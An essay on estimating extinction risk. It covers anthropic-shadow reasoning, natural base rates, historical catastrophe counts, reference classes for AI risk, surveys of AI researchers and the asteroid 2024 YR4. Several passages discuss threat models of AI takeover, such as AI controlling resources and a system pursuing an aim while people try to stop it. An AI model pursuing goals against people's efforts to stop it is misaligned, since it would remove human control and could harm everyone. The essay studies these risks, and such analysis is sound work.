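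They also cite archaeological evidence that modern human behaviour, such as making symbolic art, became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, though there are signs of it in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago. This gap of more than 100,000 years is good evidence against a fixed timetable for art and toolmaking, but weaker evidence against one for science, which no human group had until very recently.

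### From a coin to a volcano

Thomas thinks all these corrections are unnecessary, because what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, and it does not matter in itself that they could not easily have had different evidence.

An example about fishing seems to refute this. Sarah fishes in a pond using a net with six-inch holes, and catches only fish longer than six inches. Her catch is no evidence about how many small fish there are. People who believe in the anthropic shadow think of fatal eruptions as the small fish. Thomas changes one detail: somebody carefully designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, and Sarah knows it. Now the big holes are strong evidence that the pond has no small fish. Sarah could not have caught a small fish in either version, so her inability to catch one can't be what makes the original catch uninformative. It is uninformative because the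 size of the holes in the original net has no connection to what lives in the pond.

The same goes for ordinary survivorship bias. If David seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, he learns nothing about the diet from the fact that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. If he had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had lived to 100, he would have learned a lot about it.

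Thomas starts with an ordinary coin to work out which version human survival resembles. Jacob flips his coin many times to learn its chance of landing heads, and the proportion of heads is *f*. With enough flips, he should become confident that the chance is close to *f*.

Next, Jacob has a dog, Gemma, who sometimes barks when she sees heads. Jacob knows the chance that she stays quiet at each one, which is Q. This time she never barks. Her silence would be evidence of few heads if Jacob hadn't already counted them. If there were ten heads, the chance of silence was Q to the power of ten whether or not the coin was fair, so he learns nothing more about the coin from her silence.

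Thomas then replaces the coin with a supervolcano. Before each generation on Earth, an eruption occurs with unknown chance P, and life survives each eruption with known chance Q. Jill lives on Mars, where everyone is safe, and studies Earth's geology. She finds that eruptions have occurred with frequency *f* and that none of them ended life. An eruption corresponds to heads and a fatal one to a bark, so Jill is in the same position as Jacob and should conclude that P is close to *f*.

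Jack lives on Earth at the same time as Jill and has the same geological record. Jill would have been around to see a fatal eruption and Jack would not, which is the difference the anthropic shadow is about. Yet they can share all their evidence, so both can know Q, the number of eruptions so far, and that Jack and Jill both exist. The only remaining difference is that Jack knows "I am Jack" and Jill knows "I am Jill". Thomas sees no reason why either of these should be more probable under one value of P than under another. So if Jill should conclude that P is close to *f*, Jack should too.

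This also applies if every eruption is fatal, in which case Jack can be certain, without digging, that there have been none. Thomas says Jack should still think P is close to zero, like someone who has watched a coin land tails 1,000 times in a row. Zero is probably a slight underestimate in both cases, but nobody would attribute the coin's result to missing observers.

### Why the correction cancels out

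A small example shows where the factor of 5.5 still enters the calculation. Suppose P is either 1/2 or 1/11 in each period, and Q is 0.1 as before. People have survived 11 periods and find that there was one eruption.

| Evidence | Probability if P = 1/2 | Probability if P = 1/11 | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival for 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 281 to 1 for P = 1/11 |
| One eruption, given survival | 39% | 9.9% | 3.9 to 1 for P = 1/2 |
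| Survival and one eruption | 0.054% | 3.9% | 72 to 1 for P = 1/11 |

The middle row shows the shadow argument. Among survivors, one eruption in 11 periods is what we would expect if P were 1/2 and more than we would expect if P were 1/11, so it favours the higher value. But survival was much less likely if P was 1/2, and this outweighs the evidence from the eruption count. The final odds of 72 to 1 in favour of 1/11 are exactly what we would get from a coin that landed heads once in 11 flips, where nobody's life depended on the result.

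Both claims are therefore true. If P is 1/2, survivors should expect to see eruptions in about 1 period out of 11. If survivors see eruptions in 1 period out of 11 over a long enough record, they should conclude that P is about 1/11. Thomas compares the mistake to neglecting a base rate in medicine. A negative test can be strong evidence that a patient is healthy, but a patient who was almost certain to have the disease before the test may still be more likely than not to have it.

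Thomas finds the same omission in the observerhood models. These models take it as given that humans became observers, but that fact is evidence of a low extinction rate, especially if becoming an observer takes a long time. Including this evidence gives a likelihood of e^(−μt) multiplied by the chance that humans would be observers by now if they had survived. That chance doesn't depend on μ, so the original bounds are unchanged, even in the model with a fixed waiting time.

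Tegmark and Bostrom leave out the evidence that our region of space has lasted the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang. Setting e^(−13.7/τ) equal to 0.05 gives a minimum interval τ of about 4.5 billion years, compared with their 2.5 billion. If Thomas is right, both papers overcorrected and made their bounds looser than necessary, which at least errs on the side of caution.

### Whether it matters who is looking

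The most disputable step is the move from Jacob to Jill, because a fatal eruption, unlike a barking dog, changes how many people ever live. Suppose Jacob had forgotten who he was and thought the world might contain either 10 people or 100. He would be ten times as likely to discover that he is Jacob in the smaller world (1 in 10 against 1 in 100), so the discovery would shift his beliefs towards that world. Facts like "I am Jacob" are called self-locating evidence. If a coin flip affects the population size, Jacob can match his confidence in heads to the coin's known chance before he learns who he is or afterwards, but generally not both.

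Thomas chooses afterwards, arguing that ordinary reasoning about chances should not depend on how many people a coin flip will eventually lead to. He accepts whatever this implies for people who have no idea who they are. This seems sensible, but other philosophers who work on such problems have chosen differently.

Taylor (2023), in *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, applies the two best-known rules for anthropic reasoning to the Cold War. Under the self-sampling assumption, people reason as if they had been picked at random from all the observers in the actual world. The self-indication assumption also makes worlds with more observers more probable from the start. Taylor supposes that a cold war carries either a 99% or a 10% risk of extinction, and that the two are equally likely beforehand. The chance of survival is then either 1% or 90%, so under both rules people alive after the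 war should favour the lower risk by 90 to 1. The rules differ only before the war, when the self-indication assumption reduces the probability of the higher risk from 50% to 43.6% because that risk leads to smaller populations.

Taylor's result is for a universe with one inhabited world. Lukas Finnveden showed that adding planets makes a difference, in a forum discussion of Thomas's paper that Rose (2024) opened under the same title, *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. Finnveden takes two planets and gives equal probability to a 50% and a 10% risk of extinction per period. After one period of survival, the higher risk has a probability of 38.5% under self-sampling and 35.7% under self-indication. Self-sampling leaves a slight shadow-like effect, but survival still makes the higher risk less probable than it was before.

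The full anthropic shadow effect is possible, but Crisford (2022), in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, found that it requires a very large number of inhabited planets and an odd choice of reference class, the set of observers that people imagine having been picked from. The set has to include only observers at the same point in their planet's history. With enough planets, some observers will reach that point whatever the risk is, so reaching it is no evidence of safety. Crisford objects that the choice is arbitrary and that "the same point" has no clear meaning once the set includes aliens. It could mean 4.5 billion years after the planet formed, or 100,000 years after somebody first used language.

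In the comments on Rose's post, the writer Scott Alexander suggested that reasoning about one's own existence may require accepting odd reference classes. Another commenter, Trammell, replied that the rule needed here differs from both standard rules and that, as far as he knew, no one had argued for it.

Crisford also has a more practical objection. Suppose you play Russian roulette with one of two identical-looking guns. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You pull the trigger and survive. If survival is no evidence about which gun you picked, you should not care whether you keep it or switch for a second round. But players who keep their gun have about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while players who switch have about 1 in 1,000. A commenter on Crisford's post objected that people should consider only the histories in which they exist to observe anything,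 but later withdrew the argument. Anyone who still accepts that argument needs to explain why they would keep the gun.

Alexey Turchin and two anonymous co-authors defend the anthropic shadow. In their toy example, a sterilising catastrophe strikes Earth-like planets with a half-life of 100 million years, so the chance that the Earth would last 4.5 billion years is about 1 in 35 trillion. If another universe had a half-life of 200 million years, about six million times as many of its planets would survive (the paper gives 500 million, an arithmetical slip), and observers should expect to be there. Turchin replies that this reasoning can only favour the safest kind of planet that is physically possible. If all habitable planets are dangerous, the Earth is dangerous too and has survived by luck.

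That is true, but the belief that all habitable planets are dangerous has to come from physics or geology, not from the Earth's long history. Somebody with good evidence for that belief should worry about the Earth despite its history.

Turchin also argues that the world may be fragile, like an overinflated balloon, so that a small human push could set off a catastrophe that has been building up unseen. The main example is runaway global warming. This concern is reasonable where people push a system outside its past range, but it doesn't depend on an anthropic shadow. Survival at past temperatures and carbon dioxide levels is limited evidence about the danger at levels the Earth has not experienced, even if every past catastrophe left plenty of witnesses.

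Selection does distort estimates of other planets' safety that are based on the Earth's history. Alexander asked how Thomas would explain why people live on one of the few planets that can support life. Trammell answered that the Earth's long survival is evidence that the Earth is hospitable, but would be poor evidence about other planets. Ćirković's 2007 paper was largely about other planets, particularly whether the Earth's history of catastrophes is typical of them. Astronomers who judged the galaxy by the Earth would probably overestimate how safe it is, because they could only live on a planet where life had survived.

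### Evidence that does not depend on human survival

For some hazards, we can check the Earth's record without settling any of this. The Moon is close enough to the Earth to encounter much the same asteroids, and it has no rain or wind to wear its craters away. If an asteroid big enough to kill everyone on Earth hit the Moon instead, people would survive to count the crater. So if the Earth had merely been lucky, the Moon should have more large craters for its size and age than the Earth's history would lead us to expect. The comparison needs some care with the very largest impacts, because the Moon has only about a thirteenth of the Earth's surface area and will have had few of them.

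The telescope surveys of nearby asteroids are another check, since they do not rely on the past. Astronomers can also look at other stars. Ćirković describes the nearby star Tau Ceti, whose dust disc may hold around ten times as much comet and asteroid material as the Solar System, although the star seems to be about twice as old as the Sun. Any Earth-like planet there would probably suffer far more impacts than the Earth has.

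Other large mammals offer a check on past eruptions, which the Moon does not record. Ćirković's example was an eruption like Toba, and he cites a speculative hypothesis that Toba left only about 1,000 people alive. If humans survived by luck, other large mammals should also show signs of a disaster. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report that most great apes had no population collapse around that time, with the possible exceptions of eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans. Some climate records from Africa show no severe volcanic winter, and people in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption. A severe but brief catastrophe is still possible, but the evidence gives little support to the idea that humans had only a 10% chance of surviving an eruption on that scale.

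### What carries over to AI

If people can't discount the survival record for volcanoes, they can't discount it for AI either. Humanity's survival counts against the claim that each AI system built so far had a substantial chance of killing everybody, just as it would count against a similar claim about past eruptions.

How much survival counts as evidence depends on how much its probability differs between the competing views. In Taylor's Cold War example, the probabilities were 1% and 90%, so survival moved the odds a long way. But someone who expects a catastrophe only from much more capable AI systems would also have expected people to survive the present ones. Survival hardly changes the odds between that view and a more optimistic one, because its probability is close to 100% under both. This is a good reason not to take much comfort from AI's short record, and it doesn't depend on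 missing observers.

An anthropic shadow could hide only disasters that leave nobody alive. Taylor reports Michael Vassar's remark that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors who rebuilt, so if such wars were likely, we should expect to find the remains of one. An AI disaster that killed a million people would likewise leave billions of witnesses, so no selection effect can explain why nobody has seen one.

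Karlin (2025), in *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*, applies the shadow to AI's future. He assumes that most observers belong to histories in which humanity survives, and that advanced AI is near and very dangerous. If so, he argues, something will probably delay it, such as an AI-related bioterrorist attack or a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, where most of the best chips come from. One commenter called the whole idea magic under a new name. Turchin commented that even on Karlin's assumptions a five-year delay would be too short, and that the delay would have to last something like 1,000 years at roughly the present level of civilisation.

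The usual rules of anthropic reasoning don't support Karlin's conclusion on their own. Taylor compares a history of a billion humans with one of a trillion. For someone among the first billion, self-sampling favours the shorter history by 1,000 to 1, and self-indication leaves the two equally probable. To favour the long history, Karlin has to assume that its inhabitants simulate or remember enormous numbers of people like us, which is a large assumption to base a forecast of war on.

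A related argument treats repeated failures as a sign that success would have been disastrous. When the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, kept breaking down, some people joked or wondered whether a working collider would have destroyed the world, so that people survived only in histories where it broke. One could say the same about a series of failed attempts to train a powerful AI system. Suppose each attempt has a chance *r* of failing for some ordinary reason, such as faulty hardware. The chance of ten failures in a row is *r* to the power of ten whether a working system would be harmless or deadly, so the failures are no evidence that it would be deadly. *Anthropically Blind*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reaches the same conclusion about accidents at the collider.

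Near misses, in which an AI system does something dangerous and people contain it, correspond to the eruptions that Jack's ancestors survived. On Thomas's analysis, their frequency is a fair guide to how often such events happen and needs no correction, such as multiplying by 5.5. But Jack knew the chance of surviving each eruption, and nobody knows the chance of surviving an AI accident. Past survivals are some evidence about it. If the chance were only 0.1, ten survivals in a row would have a probability of one in ten billion. Someone who began by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely would, after ten survivals, put the chance that the next accident is fatal at 1 in 12.

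That figure depends on the next accident being like the last ten, which is doubtful if the systems are becoming more capable. Investigating the accidents themselves would also be more informative. The risk from the next accident is lower than 1 in 12 if a safeguard stopped each earlier one as its designers intended, but it may be much higher if people were saved by a coincidence, such as an engineer happening to look at the right screen.

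## Using natural base rates to estimate AI risk

Some critics of AI risk argue that the base rate of human extinction is enough to show that extinction is very unlikely, without any study of accidents or near misses. Humans have never gone extinct, so these critics put the base rate at zero or close to it. Good forecasters start from a base rate, they argue, so a forecast for AI should start near zero too.

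Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* cites Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's observation that the best forecasters typically begin with a base rate and then adjust it. This is a sound way to forecast. Humans have never gone extinct, but it is a mistake to infer that the base rate is near zero for every hazard, including new ones.

Starting from a probability of exactly zero would be wrong for any hazard, because new evidence multiplies the odds and so could never raise the estimate. The starting probability has to be small but positive. For natural hazards, it can be based on the record of human survival, which implies an extinction rate that is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year. That limit does not apply to new hazards such as AI, because people have lived with asteroids and volcanoes for 200,000 years but with capable AI for almost none of that time.

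A 40-year-old who has never broken a bone has good evidence that their ordinary life is fairly safe. If they take up motorcycle racing, a sensible insurer won't base the premium on those 40 years, because none of them included racing.

### Ten years instead of 200,000

The formula behind the natural ceiling, μ = −ln *L* / *t*, works for AI as well. Suppose that people have lived with advanced AI for ten years, which is generous, since OpenAI released ChatGPT only in late 2022. With *L* = 0.1,

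$$\mu = \frac{2.303}{10} \approx 0.23 \text{ per year}$$

The ceiling on the annual rate of extinction from AI is 0.23, which is 20,000 times the ceiling for natural hazards, because our record of surviving alongside advanced AI is 20,000 times shorter. A rate of 0.23 means a 21% chance of extinction in any one year and a 90% chance within a decade. People would have to survive alongside advanced AI for 230 years to bring the ceiling down to 1% a year, and for 2,300 years to bring it down to 0.1%.

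The figure of 0.23 is an upper bound on the risk, not an estimate of it. The bound depends only on the length of the record, so a brand of toothpaste that went on sale ten years ago would get the same one. A rate of one in a billion fits ten years of survival even better than 0.23 does.

The calculation also assumes a constant hazard, but AI systems are becoming more capable. If the hazard instead doubled every year, the eleventh year would be slightly more dangerous than the previous ten combined. By the same test, ten years of survival could not rule out a 90% chance of extinction in the eleventh year. There is no particular reason to expect a yearly doubling, but any steep rise would make the early years a poor guide to the later ones.

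### Inferring a high AI risk from a low natural one

A tiny natural risk also doesn't imply that human-made risk, including AI risk, is large. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think that human-made extinction risks are probably greater than natural ones, but they argue for this separately from their bound on natural risk and concede that the argument "relies far more on speculation".

The natural bound implies that if the risk of extinction from AI is above 1 in 14,000 a year, or about 0.7% a century, it is almost certainly greater than the risk from all natural causes combined. Whether the risk from AI is that high depends on facts about AI, which the fossil record doesn't contain.

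AI's share of extinction risk can be large even if the risk from AI is small. Suppose that natural causes carry an extinction risk of one in a million a year and AI carries one in 100,000. AI would then account for 91% of their combined risk, but its chance of causing extinction over a century would be only 0.1%. Better evidence about natural risk can't change that chance. For example, when geologists found that the Ethiopian fossils were at least 233,000 years old, the bound on natural risk fell by about a seventh, but AI became no more dangerous.

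### Catastrophes since 1500

The base rate for disasters short of extinction is well above zero. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters, and found 85 events that each killed at least 0.1% of the people then alive. Only three were natural disasters, compared with 33 wars, 28 famines and 15 epidemics.

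Since 1500, 11 events have each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade. That rate, about 2% a year, implies a 39% chance of at least one more in the next 25 years. Events that kill 10% are about a tenth as common, at 0.2% a year, or 5% over 25 years.

There is good reason not to extend this pattern, in which disasters ten times as deadly are a tenth as common, beyond the data to extinction. Doing so would give an extinction rate of 0.02% a year, or 1 in 5,000, which is well above even the most conservative ceiling on natural risk. Had humans faced that rate for 200,000 years, their chance of surviving would have been e^(−40), far less than one in a trillion. Their survival doesn't quite contradict the extended pattern, since early humans could not have fought a world war.

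In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal extends a similar pattern in the deaths from more than 13,000 terrorist attacks and gets a three-in-a-billion chance of extinction over 50 years. titotal advises readers not to take the number seriously. It assumes that the trend continues for seven orders of magnitude past the evidence, and if the line curved down very slightly, the estimate would be at least a thousand times lower.

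The estimated rate also depends on which years are counted. Steinhardt counts nine famines and five major wars in the first half of the twentieth century but only one of each in the second half. The worldwide calm since about 1960 may last, in which case 2% a year is too high for today, or it may be due to luck. Older disasters are also more likely to be missing from the lists, which would make the true historical rate higher.

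New technology was not the direct cause of most of these catastrophes. Steinhardt concludes that being a new technology does not by itself put AI far above the base rate, and looks instead for features that AI shares with the things that did cause them. AI systems can copy themselves and adapt quickly, as pathogens do. They might also coordinate in large groups, as armies do, or cause political unrest by taking people's jobs. On this basis, Steinhardt expects AI to add 10 percentage points to the 5% chance that a catastrophe will kill a tenth of humanity within 25 years.

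The 5% comes from the historical count and the 10 points from Steinhardt's judgement, so the two figures deserve different amounts of trust. The shared features are a reason to look more closely at AI, but they don't establish a rate. Ordinary computer viruses, for example, also copy themselves, and none has killed close to 1% of the world's population.

### Five reference classes for extinction

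Freitas-Groff tried to estimate the chance that superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people in all areas, would cause human extinction within fifty years. The estimates come from five reference classes, each containing several measures.

| Reference class | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species lost after a more capable one appeared | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
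| Past inventions that might have seemed threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Serious defects in consumer products | 0.00000002% | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Harm from AI systems so far | 0 | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Known extinction threats | 0 | 0.06% | 0.005% |

(For AI systems so far, the document gives a highest estimate of 0.1%, but that is the figure for ten years. The same yearly rate comes to about 0.5% over fifty.)

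Freitas-Groff's overall range is from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The same estimates average about 4% or about 0.03%, depending on the method. The 4% is an ordinary weighted average, which the highest estimates dominate. The 0.03% is a geometric mean, which treats each tenfold step up or down equally. For example, the ordinary average of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, while their geometric mean is 0.1%.

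An ordinary average makes sense if one of the estimates is right and we don't know which, while a geometric mean makes more sense if they are all rough measurements of the same thing. These classes seem closer to the first case, which favours the ordinary average and its higher figure. But that figure also depends on the weights, which Freitas-Groff set partly by intuition, giving the most weight to displaced species.

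The class of known threats has the lowest average. One reason to include it is that killing every human is hard whatever the cause, including AI. However, the estimates for asteroids are low partly because large asteroids rarely hit Earth, which has no bearing on AI. When Freitas-Groff looks at the risk per event, the average rises more than twentyfold, to 0.12%. The class also includes only threats whose risk someone has estimated from data, so it leaves out the ones that most resemble AI. Freitas-Groff expects the class's average to be too low for AI, mainly because a system pursuing a goal could kill people who would survive an accident.

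Critics who say that every earlier panic about technology came to nothing are using the class of past inventions. This is a better argument than the one from human survival, because AI really is an invention. Freitas-Groff went through a timeline of inventions, picked out those that might have seemed capable of causing extinction, and started from a standard prior that acts as if half an extinction and half a harmless invention had already happened. After *n* inventions and no extinctions, the estimated chance that the next one causes extinction is

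$$\frac{0.5}{n+1}$$

Sorting the inventions into nine broad categories gives 5%, while counting 81 of them separately gives 0.6%. The half in the numerator comes from the prior, since no invention has caused human extinction. A prior that treats every chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely would change the formula to 1/(*n* + 2) and raise the 5% to 9%. Freitas-Groff suggests treating such figures as something like an upper bound, because they ignore everything else we know. But the false alarms are also weak evidence of safety, since even 81 of them can't bring the estimate much below half a percent unless the forecaster already thought extinction was unlikely.

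The data on harm from AI systems are even thinner, with at most a few dozen incidents in which anybody died. Freitas-Groff fitted several statistical curves to these data and extended them to estimate the yearly chance of an incident that kills eight billion people. Some curves gave a chance of zero, and one gave 1 in 10,000. None of the curves passed a test of fit. As titotal points out, even a curve that fit well would describe current AI systems, while people are worried about future ones.

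Product defects barely qualify as a reference class for extinction. The highest estimate based on them is the share of car models that manufacturers recall within fifty years, and the lowest is a rough chance of dying from contaminated meat. These estimates differ by a factor of nearly three billion.

Freitas-Groff was surprised that the same approach gives a much higher probability of AI taking over resources than of AI causing extinction. On average, the classes suggest that AI would control about 16–26% of the resources now available to humans. The cases include humans, who use about half of all land, and companies, which hold more than half of the world's assets. But control of resources isn't always a disaster for everyone else. People own companies and often benefit from them, and an AI system that ran factories exactly as their owners wished might count towards the total.

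### Species displaced by more capable ones

The highest estimates come from comparing what AI might do to humans with what humans have done to other animals. Freitas-Groff quotes Bostrom's point that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. About half of the species of megafauna, the largest land animals, died out between roughly 40,000 and 4,000 years ago, as humans spread across the world. The losses were 62–80% in the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, and 11–26% in Africa and Eurasia.

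Freitas-Groff likens this difference to the worry that AI capabilities could jump too fast for people to adapt. Steinhardt gives a similar explanation, that animals in Africa and Eurasia had evolved alongside humans or their ancestors and had time to develop defences. But the climate was also changing. Steinhardt relies on a scientific review that attributes nearly all the extinctions in Australia and most in North America to humans, but most of those in Eurasia to the climate.

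All these animals died out after the spread of a single species, so although there may be a hundred of them, they are only one example of a more capable species arriving. Freitas-Groff tries to allow for this by counting other clever animals that caused no known extinctions. Dividing the 50% loss by the eight living species of great ape gives 6%, and dividing it by 450 species of primate gives 0.1%. Joe Carlsmith, whom Freitas-Groff quotes, makes the same point with chimpanzees, which are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice.

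Whether the division is fair depends on why humans were different from the other apes. If any lead in intelligence is dangerous, the other apes' harmless record is good evidence against the comparison. But if the danger begins only at a level of ability that no other ape reached, the other apes are irrelevant and dividing by eight understates the risk.

Humans are also unusual potential victims. The animals that died out were mostly large and slow to breed, and many lived on only one continent. People breed slowly too, but there are more than eight billion of them, they live almost everywhere, and they can see a threat coming and organise against it. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins write that humans are so different from other species that there are "no similar extinctions to draw on".

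Steinhardt explains that most predators don't wipe out their prey because they starve when it becomes scarce. Humans could hunt a species of megafauna to extinction because they had plenty of other food. A newcomer is therefore most dangerous when it doesn't depend on its victims. Current AI systems depend on people to make their chips, run their power stations and repair their machines. A system that killed everybody would soon stop working unless machines could do all of this. The comparison with megafauna becomes stronger as more of that work is automated.

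Humans took thousands of years to exterminate the megafauna and caused practically no extinctions in their first fifty years. To get a fifty-year figure for AI, Freitas-Groff estimates how many computations human brains had performed by the time the animals died out, and how soon AI systems might perform as many. Freitas-Groff gives this measure and calendar time equal weight. The 6.7% average therefore depends on the assumption that extinctions keep pace with computation, which we cannot test using animal extinctions.

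Other human species might make a better comparison than mammoths, because they needed much the same food and shelter as *Homo sapiens*. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think that our own lineage probably drove some of them extinct, and the case is strongest for the Neanderthals. If that happened to one of about 18 known species of *Homo*, the rate is 6%. But several of the 18 died out before *Homo sapiens* existed, so our species could not have displaced them. All the others that were still alive when *Homo sapiens* appeared have since died out, so counting only those gives a rate of 100% if *Homo sapiens* caused every extinction. It probably didn't, because changes in climate may explain many of the losses, and some Neanderthals interbred with *Homo sapiens*, which is why many people today carry a little of their DNA.

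### From a starting point to an estimate

A base rate is still a useful starting point, as long as forecasters explain why their estimates differ from it. Freitas-Groff recommends multiplying the starting odds by how many times more probable the new evidence would be if AI were going to cause extinction than if it were not.

Suppose a forecaster estimates the risk from AI at 10%. If they started from the 0.005% for known extinction threats, their evidence about AI has to multiply the odds by about 2,000. The factor is less than 3 if they started from the 3.9% for past inventions, and about 1.5 if they started from the 6.7% for displaced species. A forecaster who starts with displaced species is therefore relying mostly on the choice of reference class to argue that AI is dangerous.

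An argument would need strong evidence to justify a factor of 2,000, but such evidence is possible. A lottery ticket holder starts with odds of millions to one against winning, and a single line in a newspaper can rightly convince them that they have won. For AI, the evidence would have to concern what Steinhardt calls "what's actually new", such as whether a system can keep itself running without people or pursue an aim while people try to stop it. Researchers can investigate both before any extinction happens.

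The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to basing policy on any such figures, but working through the odds can at least show where two people disagree. If both find the arguments about AI equally persuasive and each multiplies their starting odds by three, the one who began with known extinction threats ends up at 0.016%, and the one who began with past inventions ends up at 11%. They could keep debating those arguments without getting any closer, because they disagree only about whether AI belongs with asteroids or with earlier inventions.

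## The asteroid argument: calculated probability and expert opinion

One way around the choice of reference class is to ask the people who study the hazard. Astronomers can work out how likely an asteroid is to hit the Earth, so perhaps AI researchers can do something similar for AI. Tegmark's comparison depends on this idea. The essay borrows its title from *Don't Look Up*, a film in which scientists find an object on course for the Earth and can't get politicians or the public to act. Its argument has three premises:

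1. If half of all astronomers gave an incoming asteroid at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction, people should make a serious effort to deflect it.
2. Half of AI researchers give AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction.
3. An estimate from AI researchers deserves the same response as an estimate from astronomers.

If all three premises are true, people should make a serious effort to steer AI away from a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) that nobody can control. Tegmark states the first two premises and assumes the third without stating it. Hardly anyone would reject the first, and the second is easy to check because it is a claim about a survey, but the third has most of the argument's weaknesses.

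### The surveys of AI researchers

The second premise comes from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by AI Impacts, a research group. The group wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 (17%) replied. In one question, respondents had to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

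Two smaller, randomly chosen groups got more direct questions. One group estimated the probability that advances in AI would one day wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. The other estimated the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause either result.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023 with authors from six publication venues. 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15%, and some of them got a new version of the extinction question with a hundred-year limit. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results from both years.

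| Outcome | Answers, 2022 | Median, 2022 | Answers, 2023 | Median, 2023 | Share giving at least 10%, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad in the long run (e.g. extinction) | 559 | 5% | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI | 149 | 5% | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from failure to control AI | 162 | 10% | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI within 100 years | – | – | 655 | 5% | 41% |

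Tegmark's "half" fits the 162 people who answered the question about control. It nearly fits the general question too, since 48% of respondents in 2022 put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. But on the most direct question, at least half of the 149 respondents answered 5% or less. "Extinction" is also stronger than the survey's wording, because respondents could have been thinking of a future where humans survive without power. The premise is defensible as a rough summary, but it relies on the more alarming of the available numbers.

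The control question should have produced a lower number than the direct one. Losing control of AI is only one way for AI to cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more probable than extinction from AI in general. AI Impacts suggests that the gap may be noise, since different people answered the two questions, or that respondents may have found a specific story more believable than a vague one. The medians also make the gap look bigger than it is. In 2023, 47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% on the direct question, and 51% did on the control question. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, a shift of four points across the halfway mark was enough to double the median from 5% to 10%.

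Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how the survey framed its extinction questions, and other critics suspected that worried researchers were more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) answers the second criticism well. The invitation mentioned the future of AI progress but not its risks, and about 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it. Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as respondents overall.

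This is good evidence that worried volunteers did not inflate the median, but it also weakens the comparison with astronomers. People who had at most discussed the subject a few times gave the same answer as people who had studied it, so expertise can't have influenced the answer much.

The medians also don't show how widely experts disagree. A quarter of the respondents in 2022 put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, who puts it at effectively zero.

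The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives newer figures, from May and June 2026. They are for an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years, a less severe outcome than extinction. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10% if it is rapid enough for AI to match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

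### How astronomers calculate the chance of an impact

To calculate the chance that a known asteroid will hit the Earth, astronomers start with telescope images that show its position against the background stars. Each measurement has a small error, so many slightly different orbits fit the images. A computer projects each orbit forward to the date of the possible impact, which gives a region where the asteroid might be. The chance of an impact is roughly the share of this region that the Earth takes up, with more weight on the orbits that fit the images best.

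Astronomers did this in public for 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across that a telescope in Chile discovered in late 2024. It had a small chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. According to Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all*, an impact would have had the force of several atomic bombs and could have devastated a city. Sky at Night Magazine lists how the estimated chance of impact changed as observations came in.

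| Date in 2025 | Chance of hitting the Earth |
|---|---|
| 29 January | 1.2% |
| 7 February | 2.3% |
| 17 February | 2.6% |
| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 19 February | 1.5% |
| 20 February | 0.28% |
| 23 February | 0.005% |

New observations caused both the slow rise and the sudden collapse by narrowing the range of the asteroid's possible positions. Suppose that these positions form a line a million kilometres long, all equally likely, and that the Earth, which is about 12,800 km across, sits somewhere on the line. The chance of a hit is then 1.3%. If new observations shorten the line to 410,000 km and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1%. If they shorten it a little more and the Earth is no longer on it, the chance falls to zero. The European Space Agency's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* describes this rise and fall as a familiar pattern.

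The alarm was not the result of a mistake. When an asteroid's chance of impact is 1 in 32, more observations should eventually lower it to zero 31 times out of 32 and raise it to 100% the other time.

After astronomers had ruled out an impact with Earth, there was still a 4.3% chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon. It had become so faint that they did not expect to see it again until 2028. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* describes how a team worked out that the James Webb Space Telescope might be able to detect it during two short periods in February 2026. The telescope did detect it, and NASA (2026) announced that the asteroid would miss the Moon by 21,200 km. The estimate changed because astronomers knew the asteroid's path more precisely, not because the path had changed.

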